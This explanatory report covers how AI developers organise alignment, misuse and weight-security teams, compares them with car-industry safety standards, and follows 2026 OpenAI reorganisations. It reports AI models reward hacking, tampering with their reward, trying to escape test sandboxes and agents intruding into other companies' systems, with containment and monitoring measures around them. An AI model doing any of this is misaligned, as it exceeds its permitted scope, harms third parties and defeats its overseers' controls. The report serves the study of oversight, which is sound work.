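# How frontier AI developers can join their safety and security functions

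## What do safety and security teams do at an AI developer, and how can they be joined?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ several teams to keep those models from doing harm. An alignment team works on making a model pursue the goals its developer intends, and tests whether it does. A misuse team stops users from doing harm with the model. A weight-security team protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from tampering and from theft, which would give the thief a copy of the model.

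An AI developer's safety and security teams often report to different executives, even though one event can concern all of them. To help them act together, a developer can merge them into one team, have them review the same plans at fixed points, or appoint a person to link them. These options differ in who manages whom and who makes decisions, and they are hard to compare without knowing what the teams do.

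### Safety and security

Safety, as engineers in older industries use the word, is protection against unintended harm, such as a malfunction or a model pursuing the wrong goal, while security is protection against intentional harm, such as theft, intrusion or sabotage. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the same distinction and illustrates it with a message that Alice sends Bob over a noisy channel. She attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again, and if the two differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

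The two professions also reason differently about risk. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that accident rates stay fairly stable, so safety engineers can estimate them from data, while attackers change their methods and look for the weakest point. Their example is a fault that occurs by chance one time in a million but that an attacker can trigger every time. Over ten million ordinary uses, it would cause about ten accidents. A safety engineer might accept that if each accident were minor, but a security engineer has to assume that somebody will find the fault and plan for the worst case.

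Safety and security work can be divided by whether someone intends harm or by the direction of the harm. Qi and colleagues start from direction, with safety work protecting the outside world from the system and security work protecting the system from the outside world. The two tests usually give the same result, but not for misuse. A user who asks a model to help write malware intends harm, so by intent the misuse team does security work. The victims are outside the system, so by direction it does safety work. This may be part of why some developers call the team "safeguards" and others "safety systems". By intent, alignment is safety work, while misuse prevention and weight protection are both security work. The intent test still leaves a grey area, since some people provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour out of curiosity.

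### What each team does

The alignment team guards against harm from the model itself. Anthropic divides this work into two parts. The first is training, which covers the methods, data and practice tasks that shape the model's behaviour. The second is evaluation and oversight, which covers tests of whether the model stays honest and harmless, and structures for managing it when it does something unexpected.

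Much of the daily work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A badly built task lets the model collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff noticed one model, during training, writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. Two months later the company froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults.

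To learn what such faults do to a model, Anthropic's researchers trained one on 80 real tasks that models had hacked or could hack. In simulations, it tried to break out of its test environment, attacked company systems and tampered with its own reward. Before that training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. The team produces findings like these, along with training data and the alignment assessments that accompany a new model.

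The misuse team guards against people who already have access to the model, mostly ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team that writes the usage policy and has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety help it look for gaps. The team tests each model before release. When it found that a computer-use tool could help spammers, it built new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspect accounts before launch. After release, it runs classifiers, which are models that read the traffic and flag violations as they happen. Staff can then steer the model's answer, warn the user or close the account. Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so software summarises individual conversations and looks for patterns across the summaries.

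Investigators handle the serious cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists their steps: detect the activity, work out what the user was doing, identify the user where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, improve the classifiers, and share the findings with governments and others.

The team also attacks its own defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares the company's automated attacker with the people it had paid to break its biological-weapons classifiers. By Anthropic's own measurement, the automated attacker matched or beat the best human on all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifier, and it needed 24 to 48 hours where the human contests had taken weeks to months.

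The weight-security team, which usually belongs to the information security department, guards against thieves, spies and saboteurs, some of whom may be employees. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that an attacker who stole the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The standard defences come from ordinary computer security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on foundational practices that each person and program have only the access the job requires, and that critical operations require two or more administrators to act together. It also recommends dividing duties so that nobody can make a sweeping change alone, encrypting the weights, and watching for unusual behaviour by staff.

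In practice, security work includes access rules, logs, simulated break-ins and incident reports. From April 2026, Anthropic's security team cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Guarding against tampering requires other tools, such as a prototype Anthropic has built to check whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

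### What it means to report separately

A reporting line is the chain of managers from a team up to the chief executive. Any two teams in a company share a manager, if only the chief executive, so what matters is how senior that manager is. Suppose the alignment lead reports to the head of research, the misuse lead to the head of product, and the weight-security lead to the chief information security officer, and all three executives report to the chief executive. If an alignment researcher and a security engineer disagree about who may read a set of test transcripts, only the chief executive has authority over both. Unless a rule covers the case, they must persuade each other, take the dispute to the chief executive or leave it unsettled. Budgets, hiring and performance reviews follow the same lines, so the teams are also told different things about what is urgent.

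Teams that report separately can still work together extensively. Anthropic treats security, safeguards and alignment as separate areas, and it publishes goals for them partly to make people "coordinate with each other across reporting lines". In 2025 it announced a research team that develops monitoring for both misuse and misalignment, in close collaboration with its larger safeguards organisation. This collaboration is natural because the work uses similar tools. According to the Frontier Model Forum's report on frontier mitigations, the same filters and classifiers can detect both misuse by users and misaligned behaviour by models. The report does not cover organisational security, and the teams that protect model weights have less in common with safeguards and alignment teams in their training and equipment.

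### Where their work meets

Most of the misuse team's work stops being effective if the model's weights are stolen. Classifiers, account bans and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply when a thief runs the model elsewhere. The stolen model still has its training to refuse harmful requests, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, a short further round of training can undo this, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples. A judgement that a dangerous model is fit for release behind classifiers therefore holds only as long as the weights are not stolen. Security staff, in turn, cannot know how much protection a model needs unless the other two teams tell them how dangerous it is.

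A model that leaves its test environment is both an alignment failure and an intrusion. A security engineer would see that it reached systems it had no permission to touch, perhaps by exploiting a flaw or using somebody's password, while an alignment researcher would see that it pursued its task past the limits its developer had in mind. No person meant any harm, so by intent this is a safety failure, but it looks like an attack to the owner of the affected system. Both descriptions were used in 2026, when agents (models that act on their own through software tools) at two developers got into other companies' systems. Anthropic attributed its cases to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety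 or security categories.

The repairs also differ. Closing the security hole does not change the model's tendencies, and the next model could still exploit the hole if the developer only retrains this one. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank work on AI security. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, but the ranking came from the people they consulted.

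Tests with the safeguards switched off need stronger containment than ordinary use. Developers run such tests because a classifier that blocks hacking would also hide how well the model can hack. Without the classifier, the only protection left is the sandbox, the isolated computer in which the test runs. These tests are also the most likely to strain the sandbox, because they reward persistence and working around obstacles. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the instructions and agent software of its coding product could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than one per cent of the baseline.

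Repetition matters too, because developers run these tests thousands of times. If a model escaped in one run out of a thousand, the chance of at least one escape in a thousand independent runs would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do the following:

- cut the sandbox off from the internet by default and verify this before each evaluation
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins
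- confirm that the task has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other routes
- monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope

Setting up one such test can involve all three teams. The misuse team runs the classifiers that must be switched off, security engineers know whether the sandbox is secure, and alignment researchers know how the model behaves under pressure.

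The teams' interests do conflict over sharing information. Security staff want few people to know any given thing, while alignment researchers want many people to see how a model failed, including colleagues elsewhere who might explain it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. It centres on compartmentalisation, in which each person knows only a part, and the compartments get smaller as the expected adversary gets stronger. At the upper levels this means isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which the report acknowledges would burden daily work more than guarding weights does. The report covers trade secrets, not alignment findings, but compartments that protect against spies also exclude colleagues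 who might have recognised a model's fault.

Lin and colleagues describe a related tension, in which the transparency that helps engineers debug a model can also show an attacker its weaknesses. One compromise is to share sensitive details only within the company. Anthropic removes details of its current protections from the public version of its safety roadmap, but gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees. This doesn't protect the details from a dishonest employee. The company also wants central records of all its critical development work, so that AI can search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Such records would serve both alignment and security, but they would also be a target for theft.

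### Three ways of joining the teams

Arrangements for joining safety and security teams differ in who manages the staff, who decides when the two teams disagree, which documents both see, who receives an alert, and how a conflict reaches the top of the company.

A safety and security team is merged if one manager assigns the daily work of both kinds of specialist. Two teams with their own leads are still separate, even if both leads report to the same vice-president. A developer can also merge two of the three teams and leave the third where it was, so anyone who calls the functions "merged" should say which teams they mean. Lending staff is not a merger. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions for their return to their old jobs.

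In a shared review, separate teams examine the same plan, change or release at a fixed point, and a named person decides. That point might be the start of a large training run, a test without safeguards, or a release. A regular meeting where teams only update each other is not a shared review, because nobody decides anything. A joint alert rule comes closer. Under OpenAI's new procedure, its safety, security and research teams are expected to pause an activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A full shared review would add a named person who can depart from this default. OpenAI has said that it will also clarify who may stop or restart work after a misalignment incident.

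An interface role is a named person who carries information and settles conflicts between separate teams. Because that person manages neither team, the definition includes written authority to decide within set limits. Without it, the person is only a liaison, and every real dispute goes to the managers.

| | Merged team | Shared review | Interface role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the people | One manager for everyone | Each team's own manager | Each team's own manager |
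| Who decides a disagreement | The team's manager | The named decider, on the matter under review | The link person, within written limits; otherwise the lowest manager both teams have in common |
| Shared documents | All working documents, by default | The plan under review and each team's findings on it | What the link person, who can read both teams' files, passes on |
| Who receives an alert | One on-call rota | The team whose monitor raised it, unless a joint rule calls in both | The team whose monitor raised it, and the link person |
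| How a conflict reaches the top | Up one reporting line | From the decider to an executive, with dissent in writing | From the link person to the executive above both teams |

A developer can use both shared reviews and an interface role, and the person in that role may prepare the reviews. If the teams merge, there is little need for either, except in working with any team that stayed outside the merger.

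### Merging safety with research or product

The safety mergers described in news reports often join safety with a function other than security. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026), published in July on the technology site Engadget, reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the departing head. This kind of change joins the people who check a model with the people who build it. Other developers might join safety with the product teams that sell the model.

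Both moves change how independent reviewers are from the people whose work they review, in management, budget and authority over releases, but neither joins safety to security. A weight-security team that reported to the chief information security officer before such a reorganisation still does so afterwards, and a dispute between that team and the alignment team may have to go to an equally senior manager. A developer can reduce its reviewers' independence without bringing its safety and security teams closer together, and it can merge those two teams while keeping both independent of the people who build and sell the model.

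## How do car makers staff functional safety and cybersecurity?

Car makers protect the electronics in their vehicles from malfunctions and from attackers. They call the first job functional safety and the second cybersecurity. The industry's rules are public and specify how independent a reviewer must be, though AI developers may not be able to copy its arrangements.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a series of functional safety standards, ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Part 2 covers management. For cybersecurity, ISO and SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Companies follow both standards voluntarily, though their customers often insist on them. UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European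 Union.

### The safety manager

A company that follows ISO 26262 must appoint a safety manager for each development project. The safety manager plans the work that prevents harm from malfunctions, coordinates the people who do it and tracks their progress. The manager is also responsible for having other people check the results.

The standard doesn't prescribe an organisation chart. ISO meant companies to fit the framework into their own way of developing vehicles, and a project manager may also serve as safety manager. The company as a whole must maintain a safety culture, make sure that staff are competent, run a quality management system and have a process for resolving safety problems. A company may skip a requirement only if it can justify doing so.

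Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that develops software for cars, publishes a job description for its safety manager. The manager writes the safety plan and puts together the safety case, which is the documented argument that the product is acceptably safe. The manager also plans the safety audit, coaches the team and checks that its members have the right skills. The manager can refuse to approve a document and can take a dispute about planning to the project manager, but can only recommend a release, not decide on it.

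### Integrity levels and independent checks

The strictness of the checks depends on how dangerous a malfunction would be. Engineers rate each hazardous event for the severity of the harm (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard's lookup table converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least strict, to D. The result is the same as adding the three numbers, with a total of 7 giving level A, 8 level B, 9 level C and 10 level D. Events with lower totals need only ordinary quality management. Complete brake failure on a motorway would score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D.

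ISO 26262 calls its independent checks "confirmation measures". In a confirmation review, somebody examines a key document, such as the safety plan. In a functional safety audit, an auditor examines whether the project has followed its processes. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor uses the results of the reviews and the audit to judge whether the product is safe enough. The standard grades the independence of the people who do this work from I0 to I3:

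- I0 means that the check is recommended but not compulsory. If the company does it, the checker must be someone other than the author of the work. This applies to the audit and the assessment at level B. At level A, the standard doesn't call for either.
- I1 means that the check is compulsory and that someone other than the author must do it. This is enough for the safety plan and the safety case at levels A and B.
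- I2 means that the checker must come from outside the author's team and must not report to the same direct superior. This applies to the audit, the assessment, the safety plan and the safety case at level C.
- I3 means that the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and release authority. This applies to all four at level D.

The hazard analysis, in which engineers assign the integrity levels, needs an I3 reviewer whatever the level, because rating a hazard too low would weaken all the later checks.

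The difference between I2 and I3 is in who manages the reviewer. If a brake software engineer and a chassis hardware engineer have different direct superiors who both report to the head of chassis development, the hardware engineer could do an I2 check of the software engineer's work. An I3 check would need someone from outside the department, because the head of chassis development controls both engineers' budgets and wants the brakes finished on time. The reviewer could come from a quality department that reports to another executive, or from another company.

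Under these rules, if a safety engineer and a cybersecurity engineer report to the same manager, neither can do an I2 check of the other's work. A company can still merge the two teams, but it has to find reviewers outside the merged team for products at levels C and D.

Independence requirements also cover less work under ISO 26262 than in aviation. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compares an earlier edition of the standard with DO-254, which covers aircraft electronics. The two were equally strict about independence in checks on whether a project had followed its processes. But ISO 26262 required independence only for confirmation measures, not for engineers' routine verification of their own designs. The paper lists this among the reasons why the car standard gives less assurance in verification.

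### What the cybersecurity rules require

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't include a counterpart to the safety manager. Its 40 defined terms include "attacker" and "cybersecurity assessment" but not "cybersecurity manager". Instead, a company must assign cybersecurity responsibilities, tell people about them and give those people the authority they need. For each project, it must also assign responsibility for writing the cybersecurity plan and for tracking progress against it. The plan must state who is responsible for each activity.

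Companies therefore choose whether to use the title "cybersecurity manager", which usually goes to the person who holds most of these responsibilities. They could instead divide the responsibilities among several people or give them to the safety manager. ISO/SAE also lets companies reassign responsibilities during a project, as long as they announce the change and pass on the relevant information.

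The rules on independence are looser too. The company must have an independent audit of its cybersecurity processes, but the auditor may be an employee. A non-binding note suggests that companies can use the ISO 26262 scheme to decide how independent the auditor should be. An assessor independently judges the cybersecurity of individual products, but a company can decide that a product doesn't need an assessment. A car maker could therefore have an I3 assessor for the safety of its brakes and a less independent one for their cybersecurity.

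UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its company-wide cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The certificate is valid for up to three years. The regulation defines the system in terms of "organizational processes, responsibilities, and governance" for dealing with cyber threats to vehicles. The definition doesn't mention any particular post, so a manufacturer has to show that responsibilities are clear but can decide who holds them.

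### Rules for communication between the two

Both standards require companies to have communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity. In ISO 26262, this is part of the company's safety culture. The 2018 edition also added an annex of about two pages on how the disciplines might interact. It suggests, for example, that the teams tell each other about hazards and threats early in a project, and later check whether a security measure interferes with a safety mechanism. The annex is "informative", meaning it contains guidance and no requirements.

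ISO/SAE 21434 goes into more detail in its main text. It requires a company to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, set up channels between them and coordinate the exchange of information, such as threat scenarios and hazards, security and safety goals, and security requirements that conflict with safety requirements. It also refers to the part of ISO 26262 that covers the concept phase, so that security engineers can use the same severity ratings as safety engineers.

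Two teams could follow these rules and still not know who decides when they disagree, because a duty to communicate gives neither of them authority over the other. Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, in *Identification of Interface Related Factors Between Safety Management System and Cybersecurity Management* (2023), found that neither standard explains in detail how the disciplines should work together during concept and development. They proposed several ways of filling the gap for highly automated cars:

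- Information should flow in both directions, and the teams should share a glossary and use compatible analysis tools.
- Safety staff should sort the hazards they find and hand those that involve a cyber threat to the cybersecurity team.
- The two teams should write down who is responsible for what, much as car makers and their suppliers already do in formal agreements.
- Each side could have a service office that coordinates its information and passes it to the other. The model for this is the safety office that the International Civil Aviation Organization recommends.

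They also surveyed experts about 13 management factors that might affect the link, such as communication, training and incident investigation. The 11 participants were four functional safety experts and three cybersecurity experts from industry, three research engineers and a professor. Ten of them answered, rating how strongly the factors influenced one another. Day-to-day work practice had the strongest connections to the other factors, especially to training, while equipment had the weakest. This suggests that shared tools will achieve little unless people also change how they work. But the sample was tiny, and the survey collected opinions about influence without testing whether companies with closer links made safer cars.

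### How companies fill the posts

One option is to appoint separate safety and security managers to the same project, as Eclipse S-CORE does. The two have nearly identical powers. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *security management roles*, the security manager can refuse to approve documents, escalate planning disputes and recommend a release. Both managers take part in work on requirements and software tools, so they have regular reasons to talk. The project's table of responsibilities for security work also lists the safety manager.

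If they disagree, the Eclipse S-CORE project leads make the final decision. The project leads can also replace anyone who holds a role, which could discourage a manager from objecting strongly. As safeguards, Eclipse S-CORE's *safety management roles* provides for a public election of the safety manager from among the project's established contributors, and an external auditor examines the security work. However, S-CORE is an open-source project, and a car maker is unlikely to elect its safety managers. These pages also describe how the roles should work, which may differ from practice.

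One person or team can also do both jobs, which neither standard rules out. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles*, an opinion article, claims that in many car companies the same systems engineers are responsible for both safety and security. It criticises this arrangement for encouraging engineers to assume that a safe car must also be secure. A car can meet ISO 26262 and still be easy to hack, since its safety engineers may have planned only for accidental faults.

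The article also claims that most companies have three separate security teams: one for the vehicles, one for the company's office computers and networks, and one for its factory machinery. The vehicle team usually gets its money from the safety budget, while the other two have a separate budget. The vehicle team is therefore close to safety in its funding and daily work, but cut off from the other security specialists.

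According to Help Net Security, cybersecurity sometimes "loses when tradeoffs between safety and security are required". It says many companies do only what regulators demand because the industry hasn't yet suffered a large-scale attack. It proposes separating vehicle security from safety and bringing the three security teams together. The article contains no data, so it can't show how often security loses or whether the companies were wrong. Sometimes safety should win, for instance when a security check might block a genuine brake command. But the complaint is worth taking seriously, because a safety manager whose budget covers both kinds of work has to choose between them, and accidents are easier to predict than attacks.

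Large companies can also employ their specialists in a central department and lend them to projects. A safety manager on loan takes daily direction from the project but has a line manager outside it, who can support them in a dispute. Colleagues from the central department can review one another's work, but the review doesn't count as I2 if they report to the same direct superior. Help Net Security describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity, in which specialists stay in their own parts of the company and a new group oversees all of them.

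Finally, companies can hire outside specialists. Engineering consultancies supply safety and cybersecurity managers for single projects, which helps a small supplier that can't keep a specialist busy all year. Others supply independent checkers. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)*, for example, advertises independent confirmation measures and an analysis of gaps in a company's processes. An outside assessor can easily meet the I3 requirement because they have a different employer, although the company still pays for the assessment. A company that hires an outside safety manager still needs a separate assessor, because nobody may review their own work.

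None of these sources includes a count of how many companies use each arrangement. The best evidence about actual practice comes from *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, for which Fraunhofer AISEC, a German institute for applied security research, interviewed cybersecurity professionals from six car makers. Only four of the six companies had any strategy for managing cybersecurity risks across vehicle engineering, production and the online services that support their cars, and even those four often applied it inconsistently.

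The divisions used different words for similar things. Vehicle engineers might say "threat scenarios" where IT staff said "risk scenarios". Some divisions rated risks in spreadsheets and others in specialised software, so the company couldn't easily compare the results. Vehicle engineers understood how an attack could injure road users, but they didn't always tell their colleagues in production or online services. Everyone interviewed thought that better coordination would help a great deal with incidents that affect several divisions.

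Fraunhofer AISEC recommends a steering committee that can resolve conflicts, liaisons who carry information between divisions, a shared glossary, and a common risk scale. The interviews were about coordination within cybersecurity, so they don't show how well safety and cybersecurity teams work together. But if security specialists in the same company struggle to understand each other, safety and security engineers probably struggle at least as much.

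### A brake control unit from concept to release

This example, with invented figures, shows how the two sets of rules work together. A car maker is developing an electronic unit that controls the brakes. Every 10 milliseconds, a driver-assistance computer sends the unit a message specifying how hard to brake. The company appoints a safety manager and a cybersecurity manager, who report to different executives.

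In the concept phase, a safety engineer writes the hazard analysis and rates complete loss of braking at level D. An I3 reviewer from another department signs the review. Meanwhile, a security engineer analyses threats and finds that an attacker could get in through the car's internet connection and send false brake messages. The safety and security managers need to meet at this stage to compare their lists of hazards and threats. The safety engineer learns of a new cause of a known hazard, and the security engineer learns from the hazard analysis how severe the attack would be.

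The safety engineer has already planned to add a checksum to each message so that the unit can detect corruption. As with Alice's message to Bob, the checksum doesn't stop an attacker, so the security engineer asks for a code that depends on a secret key and wants the unit to ignore every message with the wrong code.

This creates a conflict. If a workshop replaces one of the computers and the keys no longer match, the unit will ignore genuine brake commands. The safety engineer proposes that after three bad messages in a row, the unit should switch to basic hydraulic braking, which works without the driver-assistance computer. Three messages take 30 milliseconds, and the unit must reach a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which leaves 70 for the switch. But an attacker can then turn off the assisted braking at any time by corrupting three messages in a row.

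The managers could agree to keep the switch, provided that basic braking can always stop the car and that the unit reports each event to the company's security monitoring team. The standards don't specify who decides if the managers can't agree, so the company has to choose that person and should do so before the project starts.

During development, the safety and security managers each track a separate plan. Suppose testers who simulate attacks find a flaw, and the security engineer fixes it with a more complex code that the brake unit takes longer to check. The brakes now respond later, so the safety engineer has to repeat the timing analysis. The managers therefore need a rule that neither team may change the unit's software without giving the other a chance to object. If they discover a change like this only at the end of the project, they may have to delay the release.

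**Assessment and release.** The safety manager completes the safety case, and an I3 assessor judges whether the unit is safe enough. The cybersecurity manager completes the corresponding cybersecurity case, which an independent assessor judges. Neither manager can approve the unit for sale based on these documents alone. Under ISO 26262, a person with release authority examines the results and signs the release for production. ISO/SAE 21434 has a separate decision, called release for post-development, which also covers the period after production. The same person can make both decisions at one meeting. If the two managers presented their open problems together there, the meeting would be a shared review.

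| Stage | Functional safety | Cybersecurity | Why the managers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Safety engineer writes the hazard analysis; I3 reviewer signs the review | Security engineer writes the threat analysis | To compare hazards with threats and settle conflicting requirements |
| Development | Safety manager maintains the safety plan | Cybersecurity manager maintains the cybersecurity plan | To check how each team's changes affect the other |
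| Assessment | I3 assessor signs the safety assessment | Independent assessor signs the cybersecurity assessment | To make sure that both assessors examined the same version of the unit |
| Release | Person with release authority signs the release for production | Person with release authority signs the release for post-development | To present unresolved problems together |

In practice, the car maker would probably buy the brake unit from a supplier with its own safety manager and cybersecurity manager. Formal agreements between customer and supplier link the two safety managers and the two cybersecurity managers. The rules on communication between disciplines link the safety manager and cybersecurity manager within each company. But neither company's safety manager has a direct link to the other company's cybersecurity manager unless somebody creates one. If the supplier's cybersecurity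 manager changes the code on the brake messages, the news may have to pass through a colleague before it reaches the car maker's safety manager.

The managers' work continues once the cars are on the road. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the company must keep dealing with vulnerabilities until it ends cybersecurity support for the product. If a researcher finds a way to forge the secret code, the cybersecurity manager will want to send a software update quickly, because attackers may already know the flaw. The safety manager will want to test the update first, because a mistake in it could affect the brakes of every car that receives it. The company needs someone who can weigh the two risks at short notice, long after the project team has moved on.

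## How do frontier AI developers arrange these functions now?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how separate to keep reviewers from the people whose work they check, while car makers follow ISO 26262, which requires that separation for some reviewers. In 2026, AI agents at both companies got into other companies' systems, and both companies reorganized their staff that year. OpenAI joined its safety teams to its research teams and, according to press reports, put security under a different executive. Anthropic kept alignment, safeguards (its name for misuse prevention) and security as separate areas, and moved people into them from the teams that build its models.

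Senior staff at AI developers change jobs often, so a name on an organisation chart is only as good as its date.

### OpenAI in March: different executives for safety and security

In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its AGI Readiness team closed that October when its leader resigned. In February 2026, the company disbanded a third group, Mission Alignment, after 16 months, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026).

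OpenAI then moved its safety teams under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and its security teams under Greg Brockman, the president, according to press reports in March 2026. Both men presumably answered to Sam Altman, the chief executive, so he would have been the lowest-level manager over both safety and security.

### OpenAI in July: safety joins research

Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems from 2024 until he left the company in July 2026. According to TNW, which drew on a report in Wired, his work covered model alignment, reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. He therefore seems to have been in charge of much of the work that other developers divide between an alignment lead and a misuse lead.

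Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke. Chen said the reorganization was meant to give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

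If the March reports were right, safety was already in Chen's side of the company, and the July change moved it closer to the researchers. The first manager whom researchers and safety staff shared may have been Chen before the change, and was Glaese after it. Under the car industry's I3 test, safety staff under Glaese could not check the work of researchers under Glaese, because Glaese would control both groups' budgets.

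The memo, as TNW describes it, covered only safety and research. If security stayed under Brockman, the change did not bring it closer to safety and may have added a step between them. A dispute that Jain could not settle with the security staff would now go to Glaese, then Chen, then Altman.

Other people with safety roles left at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, published in August, names Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had joined less than a year earlier. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Anyone who needed a decision from those teams that summer may have struggled to find out who could make it.

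Brockman's job was growing too. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and Axios reported that he was meeting more customers and more teams across the company than ever. If he still ran security in August, he had to divide his time between that and the effort to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. An unnamed source described the wider run of departures as an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

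### OpenAI in August: the dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

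TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over the assessments, with separate people responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

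OpenAI then disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW on 18 August, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added the denial to the top of its article and conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

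The two accounts agree on most facts. In both, different senior people handle different dangers, and neither describes Scandinaro as still running all of Preparedness. They disagree about whether the people now doing the work are still a team. If a team is a group whose daily work one manager assigns, the answer depends on how closely Jain directs the leads, which the spokesperson's statement doesn't specify. The leads could meet every day under her direction, or work in separate groups and see each other mainly at her staff meetings.

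TNW's complaint that "no single team now holds the whole picture" can therefore be true even if the denial is accurate. Jain would have the whole picture, but she is also responsible for the rest of safety. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety", but in July she was interim head of safety systems. Her job may have grown, or the spokesperson may have used a looser title.

OpenAI's statement was about capabilities, so the cybersecurity lead under Jain studies how well a model can attack computer systems. This is a different job from protecting OpenAI's own computers and model weights, which the security teams do. The two specialists would have useful information to share, because a model that is good at breaking into systems also threatens the systems that hold it. But the statement gives them no common manager below the top of the company.

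Somebody has to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold, whether or not the team still exists. TNW points out that a named team used to make that decision, and that outsiders could hold the team to it. In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold, but TNW noted that the company had not said who made the decision. The slowdown counts in OpenAI's favour, since it shows that somebody there could still delay a model after the reorganisation. TNW accepts that the order of events does not prove that the attack on Hugging Face, the reorganisation and the slowdown are connected.

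There is a reasonable case for spreading the work across teams, because warnings can pile up unread in a central risk team, and that team may sit far from the engineers who know the model best. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved their analysts into engineering teams for this reason. The drawback is that each group may see the same danger differently, and a model that is moderately worrying in several areas may not alarm any of them.

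### OpenAI in October: the committees above the teams

OpenAI's oversight bodies include the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists these groups and the board members as recipients of an open letter that Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni published in October 2026, after the company dismissed them. Only the Safety and Security Committee has both functions in its name.

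OpenAI said on 9 October that the researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to the safety concerns they had raised. Korbak disagreed. He had been the company's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The public statements do not show who is right.

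OpenAI's safety and security functions overlapped in practice. Rules about sensitive information, which security normally handles, governed how a safety researcher could talk to an outside investigator. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out of the building. OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders, which fits a company where safety staff belong to research.

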